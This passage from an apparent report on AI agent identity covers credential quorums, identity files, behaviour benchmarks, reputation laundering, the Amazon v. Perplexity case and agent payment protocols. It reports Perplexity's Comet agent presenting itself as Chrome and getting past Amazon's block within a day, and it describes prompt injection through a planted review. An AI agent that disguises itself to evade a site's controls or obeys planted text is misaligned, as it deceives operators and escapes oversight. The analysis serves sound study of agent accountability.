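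A designer can check a constellation by listing the events that might affect it and counting how many factors each one reaches. Suppose trip-agent-7 has a TPM in its server, a witness that another company runs, and a security key on an employee's desk, with a quorum of two:

| Event | Server's TPM | Outside witness | Employee's key | Does the identity fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hosting company closes the account | Lost | Safe | Safe | No |
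| The witness company becomes dishonest | Safe | Leaked | Safe | No |
| A remote flaw affects a library that both chips use | Leaked | Safe | Leaked | Yes |
| An attacker takes over an inbox that resets both the server login and the witness account | Leaked | Leaked | Safe | Yes |

The set of credentials is diverse for the first two events but not for the other two, which are harder to notice in advance because you have to know which library is in each chip and where the password-reset emails go.

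### Where agents don't fit the model

The assumption that credentials fail independently is the least realistic one for agents. Mouallem and Eyal multiply the fault probabilities of separate credentials, as Eyal did in an earlier paper. That earlier paper leaves correlated faults to future work and gives two examples, keys kept in the same place and employees who defect together. An agent's credentials are often on one machine, under one administrator who may have set them all up at the same time.

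The model also requires fault probabilities, and nobody has good ones. Mouallem and Eyal know of no public studies even for people's wallets. Incident reports cover stolen developer credentials but not the ones that stayed safe, so they don't provide a rate. An estimate for one agent may also not apply to another. If a company copies the same software key to 40 servers, the key becomes almost impossible to lose, but if each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 33%.

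Eyal treats a wallet's whole history as a single moment, with each key in one of the four states. In practice, keys change state over time, and replacing lost ones quickly makes a lockout less likely. If each device has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, and Ruth replaces a lost one within a week, the chance of a lockout under her two-out-of-three rule falls from 0.03% to roughly 0.001% a year. But she can only replace a device if she knows something is wrong. People notice a missing phone, whereas a copied key keeps working as before, so quick replacement does much less to prevent break-ins.

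The assumption that messages may take any length of time suits a routine request, because an airline won't wait three days to see whether somebody objects to a booking. It suits recovery less well, because a service can delay replacing a key, warn the owner through every channel it has, and cancel the change if she objects. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (2024), by Maram and colleagues, analyses mechanisms of this kind, which rely on messages arriving within a known time. Under that condition, exchanging messages with the owner can achieve more than applying a fixed rule. An agent's principal would still have to read the warning in time, and the warning would have to go to the principal rather than to an inbox that the agent manages.

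Mouallem and Eyal's mechanism makes a single decision about who the owner is. A service that deals with agents can use a different rule for each action, so that one factor is enough to search for flights, two are needed to book a flight, and only a quorum that includes a person's own device can enrol a new key. The calculation still works, but the designer has to repeat it for each rule.

The model also assumes that the owner and the attacker are separate, which prompt injection undermines. If an attacker plants a hotel review that steers trip-agent-7, all of the agent's credentials still count as safe because nobody else has them. By the model's definition, the mechanism succeeds even though the attacker gets the booking.

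## Whether the same credential still means the same agent

Even a well-chosen quorum establishes only who controls an agent's keys. If the travel company replaced trip-agent-7's model overnight, the keys would still work, and the airline would be trusting a program it had never dealt with based on another program's record. Several researchers asked in 2026 whether something other than a key could preserve an agent's identity through such a change.

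### Six files and a degree of resilience

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the agent's software usually replaces the older messages with a summary that loses details. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) treats this as a loss of identity as well as information. It compares the problem with the case of Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who could no longer form new memories but could still perform complex tasks and respond to music. Menon concludes that human identity survives such damage because it rests on several kinds of memory, and that an agent's identity should also rest on several kinds.

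Menon's open-source program, soul.py, keeps an agent's character and its memories in separate text files. It has two files so far, and Menon proposes four more:

| File | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, values, limits on behaviour, style | Working |
| MEMORY.md | A log that grows after every exchange | Working |
| PROCEDURES.md | Lessons about what works | Proposed |
| SALIENCE.md | How much each project or preference matters | Proposed |
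| RELATIONS.md | Whom the agent works with, and on what terms | Proposed |
| IDENTITY_HASH.md | Core values, style and red lines, for checking later behaviour | Proposed |

Menon calls each file an anchor. An agent has "anchor resilience" of degree k if it keeps its identity after completely losing k − 1 of its anchors. An agent with a single memory store has degree 1, because losing the store destroys everything. Menon puts soul.py at degree 2. If the log disappears, the description of the agent's character remains, and if the description disappears, the log contains memories that could help somebody reconstruct it.

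No experiment supports that figure, and an identity that somebody has to reconstruct hasn't quite survived. Menon also counts an ordinary agent's system prompt and conversation history as variants of a single store. But the first version of soul.py copies both its files into the system prompt, so it isn't obvious why they should count as two anchors. If the files are in the same folder, one careless command can delete both.

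Menon also offers a theorem about what remains after anchor j fails:

```
remaining identity  ≥  1 − w_j − (sum of δ_i over the surviving anchors)
```

Here w_j is the share of the identity that the lost anchor contributed, and δ_i is the damage to surviving anchor i from its dependence on the lost one. Suppose all six files contribute equally and the log disappears. If the others don't depend on it, at least 1 − 0.167 = 0.83 of the identity remains. If each of the other five loses 0.1 because it depended on the log, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.33.

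The theorem follows by arithmetic if each file makes a separate contribution and the contributions add up. Menon calls this independence an idealisation, since the log affects how the model interprets the character description. Testing it would require ablation studies, which remove one file at a time and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. Menon acknowledges that nobody has done them, so the weights and δ values are still unknown and the theorem can't be used to calculate a number for any real agent.

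The proposed test for drift has a more basic problem. The agent answers a fixed set of questions, and a program hashes the answers and counts how many bits differ from an earlier hash. A high count is supposed to show that the agent has changed. This works only if similar answers produce similar hashes, but ordinary cryptographic hashes are designed to do the opposite, and changing one comma flips about half the bits. An agent that wrote "I'll check that" instead of "let me check that" would appear to have drifted as far as one that had started insulting customers. Some special-purpose hashes do produce similar outputs for similar inputs, but Menon doesn't choose one.

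The list of anchors also leaves out the model. Under Menon's definition of continuity, an agent remains the same if it would respond to the same inputs in nearly the same way, so replacing the model could end the agent's identity even if all six files stayed intact. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because no anchor has failed.

### Testing behaviour against a written identity

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) measured how well agents follow a written profile. Each profile in their benchmark, PAI-Bench, gives the agent a name, a "parent" (the identity it descends from), a mission, a form of address for its human collaborator and an order of priorities. They installed each of 16 synthetic profiles in a new agent on each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol). Every agent answered 32 questions, each in a new conversation, giving 1,536 responses in total. The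 software reloaded the profile at the start of each conversation and prevented the agent from accessing the scoring key.

The agent software, the surrounding tools and the device stayed the same, so differences between the three sets of answers come mainly from the models. Other AI models graded the answers. For half of the profiles, Zhao and Zhao compared three graders on the same responses, with these average scores in per cent:

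| Grader | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.7 | 73.9 | 87.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 66.0 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.9 | 53.0 | 72.8 |

Every grader produces the same ranking, but the scores differ. If an airline required 70%, Luna would pass with Astra as the grader and fail with Claude. Astra and Claude gave the same grade to only 48% of the responses. Some of the generous grades broke the scoring rules, under which a response should get a zero if the agent doesn't state the required decision. Of the 42 responses with this failure, Astra gave some credit to 28 and Claude gave credit to none.

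Other results don't depend on a grader. Zhao and Zhao put the same questions to pairs of profiles whose priorities differed, so that the right choice for one was wrong for the other. An agent configuration succeeded only if it chose correctly under both profiles. On the eight profiles in the table, Luna succeeded in 22 of 28 cases, Terra in 10 and Sol in 26. Identical identity files therefore led to quite different decisions depending on the model, although each model answered each question only once.

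The agents could also state more facts about themselves than they included in their introductions. They named their parent in all 48 combinations of profile and model when asked directly, but in only one when asked to introduce themselves and explain where they came from. In a follow-up with eight profiles, the number of introductions that included the name, parent and form of address rose from none to seven when the prompt asked for those facts. A test that relied on self-introductions could wrongly indicate that an agent had lost its identity.

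Zhao and Zhao explicitly set cryptographic identity aside. An agent running a copied profile on another machine could presumably score as well as the original, so a high score can't replace a key. The benchmark treats changes to the profile as "authorised" when they arrive in a system message instead of a user's message, and the agent checks no credential. The study also compares agents that started separately and doesn't follow one agent through a change of model.

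In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a model replacement. They gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each model first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose between options in a workplace scenario, and a follow-up message challenged its choice. The experiment took 5,760 runs, including repeats and runs without the description and memories.

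All three models promised strong compliance in every run. After the challenge, Gemma 4 complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8%. Kang and colleagues report significant drift for two of the three swaps, GLM with Gemma (3.3 percentage points) and DeepSeek with Gemma (2.5). The second result is weak, since its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points and they did not correct for testing several pairs. The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two. It made no measurable difference to add an instruction telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity had not.

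### The case against rating agents

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, expect lasting identities to let agents build up reputations, so that others can delegate work to them on the basis of track records. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that such reputations would have nothing to rest on. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A reputation informs strangers about past behaviour. It also punishes bad behaviour, because a seller with poor ratings loses business and has a reason to improve.
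2. This works only under certain conditions. The rated party must persist, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, remember what happened and suffer from a bad rating. Others must be able to observe its behaviour and learn from its punishment, and a new identity must be expensive.
3. Human bodies roughly guarantee these conditions. A person can't make copies of herself, and exclusion hurts.
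4. An agent is an assembly of replaceable parts. A prompt can change its persona, its operator can erase its memory, and a copy costs almost nothing.
5. Ratings therefore attach to a name, while the configuration behind the name determines the behaviour.

They trace four failures to these properties:

| What fails | Why |
|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Its parts can change under one name, and new names are nearly free |
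| Predicting its behaviour | The model and persona that earned the rating may be gone |
| Reforming it | Its weights don't change with experience, and its operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one |
| Believing its score | The score no longer tracks trustworthiness, so it gives false confidence |

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states. Courts have never settled whether to hold the body or each personality responsible. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they don't have a single body.

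They also describe three ways to launder a reputation. The travel company could keep the name trip-agent-7 and quietly install a cheaper model. It could abandon a badly rated agent and register a new one. Or someone could copy a trusted agent, modify the copy and benefit from people's trust in the original.

Faking the ratings themselves can also be cheap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines agent registries built on ERC-8004, a protocol that ties an agent's identity to a blockchain wallet. Fabricating a reputation took only one feedback record and cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. The protocol forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by funding a new wallet and rating from there. This is good evidence against the protocol but weaker evidence for the theory of Hu and colleagues, because a marketplace for human sellers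 would have the same problem if it accepted reviews from any new wallet.

Hu and colleagues seem to go too far in calling reputation "meaningless" for agents whose behaviour shifts over time, because a past record can still predict behaviour if the shift is small. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, a record of 97% compliance would still have been a fair guide after a swap to a model that complied 94% of the time. That was a narrow multiple-choice test, and other kinds of behaviour may change much more.

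A rating can also be informative without hurting the thing rated, as reviews of washing machines are. Hu and colleagues answer a similar objection about marketplace reviews by pointing out that products are physically stable and have manufacturers who are liable for defects. That is a reason to keep an agent's configuration stable and its operator liable, and ratings might well work once both conditions were met.

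#### What they would do instead

Hu and colleagues want constraints that take effect before harm occurs. One mechanism would cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its configuration, so any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Monitoring software would compare each action with the agent's declared behaviour, and the protocol would restrict or stop any agent that deviated from it. They present this as a direction for research, not a finished design.

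The reset rule allows a reputation to mean something as long as the configuration stays the same, but it is hard to apply to memory. If trip-agent-7 adds a line to its notes after every booking, every booking resets its reputation. Leaving memory out of the rule would avoid this, but an attacker could then change the agent's behaviour by planting a false memory, without triggering a reset. Hu and colleagues mention a "granularity problem" but don't solve it. The airline would also need evidence of which model is running, and attestation of the travel company's server can't provide that if the model runs on an AI company's servers.

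### Rating the operator

An airline could avoid much of this by rating the travel company instead of its agent. The company persists when the model changes, it loses money when its rating falls, and a court can order it to pay.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses what happens without such a company. An agent with a valuable reputation can protect it for the sake of future income, or it can cheat, keep some of the money customers entrusted to it, and start again under a new name. If a new name is cheap enough, reputation alone may not prevent the cheating. Rating the company removes most of the gain from cheating, because the bad rating still applies when the company launches another agent. A known principal also matters after the damage is done. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a ruined reputation doesn't compensate the person who lost money. That person needs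 a definite link from the action to the agent and from the agent to a principal.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's agents with identifiable operators. They expect it to fail in two stages. First, as delegation chains grow, the human at the top will take the blame for actions they barely understood or controlled. Later, some agents will have no principal at all, because other agents created them or their owners abandoned them.

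The second stage is partly up to the services. An airline, for example, can refuse any agent that nobody takes responsibility for. The first stage is harder. If trip-agent-7 passes a search to another company's hotel agent and that agent misbehaves, lowering the travel company's rating penalizes the company that chose the hotel agent, not the one that runs it. Contracts between the companies could shift the cost, but the rating would still be misleading.

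Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link between an action and a human principal "thin" identity. They consider it essential but not enough, because people can't fully control agents that run for a long time with little supervision. The law would also need "thick" identity, which separates agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the right one. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", that humans own and AIs run. Every official action would carry the A-corp's digital certificate, and fines would take away money and computing power that the AIs need for their goals. It is only a prediction that AIs would respond to these fines. An A-corp could change its models and keep its certificate, so its reputation would be more like a company's than an individual agent's.

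Companies can also escape their liabilities by closing and reopening under another name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that copies itself under fresh credentials to one of these "phoenix companies". But setting up a new company takes more money and paperwork than copying a file, so an operator's name is harder to discard than an agent's.

### A new model after a good year

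Suppose trip-agent-7 has made 4,000 bookings with the airline in a year and caused 12 complaints, a rate of 0.3%. The travel company then replaces the model and changes nothing else.

The key still shows that the requests come from something that can use the travel company's chip, but it would show the same if the company had installed a much worse model. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) showed that such a change can go smoothly. They moved an established agent between two computers, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent kept its recorded identity, its memory and 22 old task numbers. They call this mechanical continuity and explicitly don't claim that the agent behaved as before.

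If the travel company leaves the old model running, both versions might sign as trip-agent-7. In their study, the old installation would not restart after the move, but that protects only against copies that follow the rules. To stop a rogue copy with working credentials, the airline or the issuer would have to revoke them.

An agent's memory may work differently when a different model reads it, even if its contents are unchanged. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which wrote notes on 48 invented histories and then answered questions from their own or each other's notes. Qwen answered 47% correctly from its own notes and 34% from Llama's, while Llama answered 38% correctly from its own and 48% from Qwen's. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead of free text, using the other model's memory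 made almost no difference.

Most of the notes' shortfall arose because the old model left out or damaged facts when it wrote them. If it never recorded that Ruth needs step-free access, the new model can't recover that from the notes. Goyal and Ray found that rewriting the notes never restored 90% of the performance a model had with its own notes. Going back to the original history reached that level in 34 of 48 cases when Qwen did the rewriting, but in none with Llama, which ran out of space. Larger models may do better, but the travel company would be wise to keep the original booking records.

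**A behaviour test** is the only one of the four that examines the new model. It should record what the agent does in realistic situations, since the models that Kang and colleagues tested all made the same promises. The travel company can run the old and new models on the same cases before the switch. Rare faults will still be hard to find. If the new model caused complaints in 3% of bookings, ten times the old rate, the first 100 bookings would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 0.3%, the airline would need about 1,000 bookings without a complaint.

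The operator's name shows who chose the new model and who will pay for its mistakes. The year's record is also some evidence of how carefully the company selects and tests models, and would be better evidence if the company had already replaced the model twice without a rise in complaints. But the company may not know about every change, because AI providers sometimes update a model without notice.

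*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of model should cancel earlier evidence about an agent and require a new check. This is safe, but if the travel company lost a year's good record whenever it reported a new model, it would have a reason not to report one. The airline might do better to let the company keep its standing but restrict the agent, for example to refundable fares, until the new model has its own record.

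## Shopping agents: what the buyer authorised and what the shop must accept

An airline that wants to restrict agents to refundable fares must know when an agent is making the booking. Amazon accuses the maker of one shopping agent of hiding that an agent is shopping, and the two companies have been in court since November 2025. Their dispute involves two separate permissions, the buyer's and the shop's. A buyer can authorise an agent to shop for her, but the shop may still not want to deal with it, however carefully she limits what it can do.

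The agent belongs to Perplexity AI, a startup that released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, describes how Comet's agent, the Assistant, shops on Amazon:

1. The customer tells the Assistant what to look for.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions for navigating the site.
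4. Comet, which runs on the customer's own computer, requests the next page from Amazon.

The Assistant impersonates the customer by working inside the customer's own account, so Amazon receives requests that seem to come from the customer alone. The internet technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that a browser agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so it works whether or not the site's owner wants it to.

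### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's answer

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) gives Amazon's version of how its dispute with Perplexity began. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

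Amazon's barrier worked only if Amazon could recognise the Assistant. Browsers send a short text with each request, called a user-agent string, that identifies their software. A string that revealed the Assistant would have let Amazon block it. Amazon and Perplexity still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first successful block.

Kaba's letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of committing computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

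Amazon argues that a customer's consent isn't enough once Amazon has told a company to stay out. It relies on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, whose website combined people's contacts from several social networks. Power's users had agreed to let it send messages through Facebook, but the court still held Power liable because it continued after Facebook told it to stop.

Perplexity replies that only the customer is visiting Amazon. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout, and argues that software has no intent apart from what its user directs. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes the company as saying, "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user."

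Amazon also argues that agents must identify themselves, as its terms of use require. Kaba writes that a shop can't monitor unidentified agents or restrict the ones that put customers' data at risk, and cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet with prompt injection. Amazon usually compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

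Perplexity instead calls the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both explanations could be right. A shop has good security reasons to know when software is shopping, but it also earns money when people look at adverts, and Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. A label identifying shopping agents would let Amazon block those that are dangerous, but also those that merely skip the adverts.

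### What the courts have decided so far

On 9 March 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained. About a week later, two judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

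On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). To win under that law, Amazon must show, among other things, that Perplexity accessed a computer and that it did so without authorisation. Smith concluded that Amazon would probably fail on access, for these reasons:

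- The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool.
- Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer. They don't communicate directly with Amazon's.
- It is therefore the customer who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.
- The law is mainly a criminal one, so judges must read any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading could also expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

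Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. Smith also found the evidence of harm weak. Amazon's security expert had described several risks, but only one involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon.

The ruling concerns only a temporary order, on the evidence available at the time, and Smith wrote that it doesn't establish a new legal regime for AI agents.

| Question | Position after the August ruling |
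|---|---|
| Does Perplexity "access" Amazon's computers under the hacking law? | Probably not, on the evidence so far |
| Is the customer's consent enough if Amazon has refused? | Undecided; Chesney thought not, but the appeals court didn't reach the question |
| Must an agent identify itself? | Undecided |
| Can Amazon restrict agents through its terms of service? | The ruling leaves it free to do so |
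| Is Perplexity liable for harm that the Assistant causes? | Undecided |

The ruling also creates a risk for customers. If the customer is the one who enters the store, she is also the one who has agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon could presumably enforce them by closing her account, which would harm her more than it would harm Perplexity.

### The return to contract law

Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

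Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence about Perplexity's own servers contradicted. New evidence about the servers could matter a good deal, because Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers. In late September, the case was back in the district court, which had not yet ruled on the new complaint or issued a final judgment on any part of the dispute.

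On 20 September, the evening before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Muse's users saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. That would protect a password from a misled model, but Muse would still be logging in as the customer.

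Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse. So far, the law has had more effect on which agents Amazon can sue over than on which ones it can block.

### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

A user-agent string is only text, so Comet can send Chrome's and a criminal's program can send Comet's. Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the IETF, adds a signature that a shop can check. Suppose the travel company behind trip-agent-7 adopted it:

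1. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. For each request, its software signs the shop's domain name, the address of that directory, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The shop, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The shop applies its own policy, such as letting the agent browse but not buy.

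The extra lines in a request might look like this (simplified, with made-up values):

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.tripco.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
                 created=1789740000; expires=1789740300;
                 keyid="kT3f..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature:       sig1=:pX8k...:
```

"@authority" is the shop's domain name. This signature is valid for five minutes and doesn't cover the page address or the contents of an order. Someone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same shop within those five minutes, unless the shop also required a single-use number.

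A valid signature proves that whoever sent the request could use the travel company's key. But none of the fields identifies Ruth or shows that she asked for anything, and the company may well use one key for all its customers. The shop would then see the same operator behind Ruth's order, a stranger's order, and an order that no customer had requested. To learn who the customer is and what she authorised, the shop also needs a login and a delegation token or mandate.

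An agent that runs on customers' own computers, such as one built into a browser, can't safely use the same private key in every copy, because somebody would soon extract it. The operator's servers could sign each request instead. Alternatively, each copy could have its own key, but the shop would then need a way to tell which keys belong to genuine copies.

The scheme is also voluntary, so it can't stop the travel company's agent from posing as Chrome, though it does prevent an impostor from posing as that agent. An operator has little reason to sign if it expects the shop to block its agent, so Web Bot Auth is most useful between operators and shops that want to do business with each other. OpenAI has used this kind of signature for ChatGPT's agent since 2025, and the card network Visa builds on the scheme in its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants recognise shopping agents.

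If Perplexity signed Comet's requests, it would satisfy Amazon's demand for identification. Amazon could then block Comet more reliably than it can now.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Payment mandates give the shop and the bank evidence of what the buyer authorised. In 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), developed with payment companies. *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) says Google wanted the protocol to establish that the agent had authority, that the request reflects what the user intended, and who is responsible if there is fraud or a mistake.

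In the version Google first published, the procedure depended on whether the buyer was present. If Ruth is at her screen, the agent finds a product and the shop signs the cart's exact contents and price. Ruth reviews them and signs a "cart mandate" with a key on her phone. The shop can't later change the price without contradicting its own signature, and Ruth can't easily deny having approved it.

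If Ruth expects to be away, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand that sets out what the agent may buy, up to what price and until when. The agent can then complete a cart mandate itself once it finds an offer that meets her conditions. The card network and Ruth's bank receive a separate "payment mandate", which shows that an agent took part and whether she was present. The bank can use this information to judge whether the payment looks like fraud.

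The second procedure is more convenient but gives weaker evidence of what Ruth approved. Her signature on a cart shows that she approved a particular suitcase at a particular price. With an intent mandate, she has approved only a description, and somebody still has to decide whether the suitcase fits it.

### Agent Mandate Credentials for companies

*Agentic AI in Payments*, a working paper by Griffin and colleagues for the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), proposes Agent Mandate Credentials. An agent could use one to prove its identity, the authority it has received and its relationship to an organisation. The credentials would be built on the vLEI, a digitally signed version of the LEI, which is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial transactions. GLEIF oversees both the LEI and the vLEI.

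The organisation responsible for the agent would issue and revoke its credential and set its limits in a policy that software can read. Suppose the travel company's agent pays hotels at the end of each month. Before making a payment, the company's bank would check that the credential can be traced to a registered company, that the company hasn't revoked it, and that the policy allows the payee and amount.

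This would help fill a gap in Web Bot Auth, since a website address doesn't identify the legal entity to sue. It would do little for Ruth when she shops for herself, because ordinary consumers don't have LEIs.

Griffin and colleagues expect agents to work in groups, often for a short time, so their organisations may have to issue and revoke credentials "on the fly". They acknowledge this could be difficult where an outside body must issue or attest something at each step. A company could avoid most of the delay by getting its own vLEI once and signing its agents' credentials itself.

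| | AP2 | Agent Mandate Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the limits | The buyer | The organisation responsible for the agent |
| What they cover | A purchase: product, price, time | The functions and rights of the organisation's agent |
| What the recipient learns | What the buyer authorised | Which organisation is behind the agent and what it authorised |
| Stage reached | A published protocol | A proposal with two pilot concepts: supplier payments and buying data for due diligence |

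The card networks are further ahead. Griffin and colleagues report that Visa and Mastercard have both processed live payments started by agents since December 2025. Visa's partners include Cloudflare, Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe, and Mastercard has its own tokens for agents and a system called Verifiable Intent. Live use shows that the systems work with real money, but not how many people shop this way. OpenAI and Stripe have another protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT, so a shop that wants to accept every agent may have to support several schemes.

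### One suitcase inside the mandate and one outside it

Ruth needs a cabin suitcase for Lisbon and won't have time to look for one. On Wednesday she signs this mandate (the layout is simplified and the values are made up):

```
agent key    9b41...
product      one cabin suitcase, at most 55 x 40 x 20 cm
price        at most 120 euros, including delivery
expires      Friday 18:00
signed       Ruth's phone
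```

On Thursday at 14:00, the agent finds two offers. The first shop charges 89 euros for a suitcase and 12 euros for delivery. The second charges 99 euros for a nicer one and 24 euros for delivery. An agent that compared only the listed prices with Ruth's limit might try to buy either.

| Check | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth signed the mandate and it names this agent's key | Yes | Yes |
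| The mandate has not expired | Yes | Yes |
| The suitcase is small enough | Yes: 54 x 38 x 20 cm | Yes: 55 x 39 x 20 cm |
| The total is at most 120 euros | Yes: 101 euros | No: 123 euros |
| Result | Accept | Refuse, or ask Ruth |

The second shop should refuse the order. If it doesn't, a payment provider that has received the limit can catch the mistake, because it knows the amount and the time.

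If the payment provider receives only a total, only the shop can check the product limit. If the first shop's suitcase were 60 cm tall, the payment would still be 101 euros, and the provider would not know that the product was wrong. The shop makes money from the sale, so it has a reason to interpret the limit loosely. A signed cart helps because Ruth can later show what the shop promised to send.

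The shops also can't enforce the mandate's limit of one suitcase, because neither knows about the other. If the agent sent the mandate to both shops and the second cut its delivery charge to 15 euros, each would see a valid order and Ruth would get two suitcases. To prevent this, the payment provider would have to record the mandate's first use.

Even the first order needs the shop's agreement. Ruth's signature doesn't oblige Amazon, or anybody else, to sell to her agent.

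### Who could bear the loss

If Ruth dislikes the 101-euro suitcase, she probably bears the loss, because the agent did what she authorised. She can still return it, since EU law usually gives online buyers 14 days to change their minds. Much the same applies if a planted review steered the agent to a poor suitcase that met all her conditions. She might have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on her contract with it.

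If the 123-euro order goes through, Ruth is in a better position. The shop could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to spend that much, because the shop had read a signed limit of 120 euros. Ruth could also tell her bank that she didn't consent to the payment. In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and banks must generally refund unauthorised ones. The bank and the shop would then settle which of them bears the loss, normally under the card network's rules.

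US law on credit cards limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The rule is written for payments made by a person other than the cardholder, so it fits a thief better than a program. If courts treated a shopping agent as the buyer's tool, as Smith did under the hacking law, a bank might argue that Ruth had made the purchase herself, with faulty software. Smith's ruling doesn't extend that far, and it leaves open whether an agent's maker could be liable for the damage.

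A business that deploys an agent faces further legal risks. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on existing doctrines that could make a principal responsible for choosing an agent carelessly, for supervising it badly or, if the principal has enough control over the agent, for its actions in general. A travel company that knew its agent ignored delivery charges and kept using it would be an obvious target for such a claim.

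Griffin and colleagues think existing law can already allocate such losses, but that reliable evidence of who authorised what is missing. When Ruth buys through an agent like Comet, for example, the shop's record contains an ordinary order from her account. Her 120-euro limit exists only in her conversation with the agent, which the shop never sees.

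## Standards work at NIST and the IETF

A shop can check Ruth's spending limit only if her agent sends it in a format the shop's software can read. Standards bodies agree on such formats, and two of them began working on AI agents in 2026. NIST, a US government agency, is mostly working out how existing standards could fit together. The IETF, where engineers write many of the internet's protocols, is extending some of those standards. Neither has published anything on agents that is legally binding, so a company can ignore their work unless a customer's contract requires it.

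### NIST's plan for company agents

In its concept paper of February 2026, NIST proposed a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercially available products and publishes guides to them. NIST suggested three kinds of agent to try:

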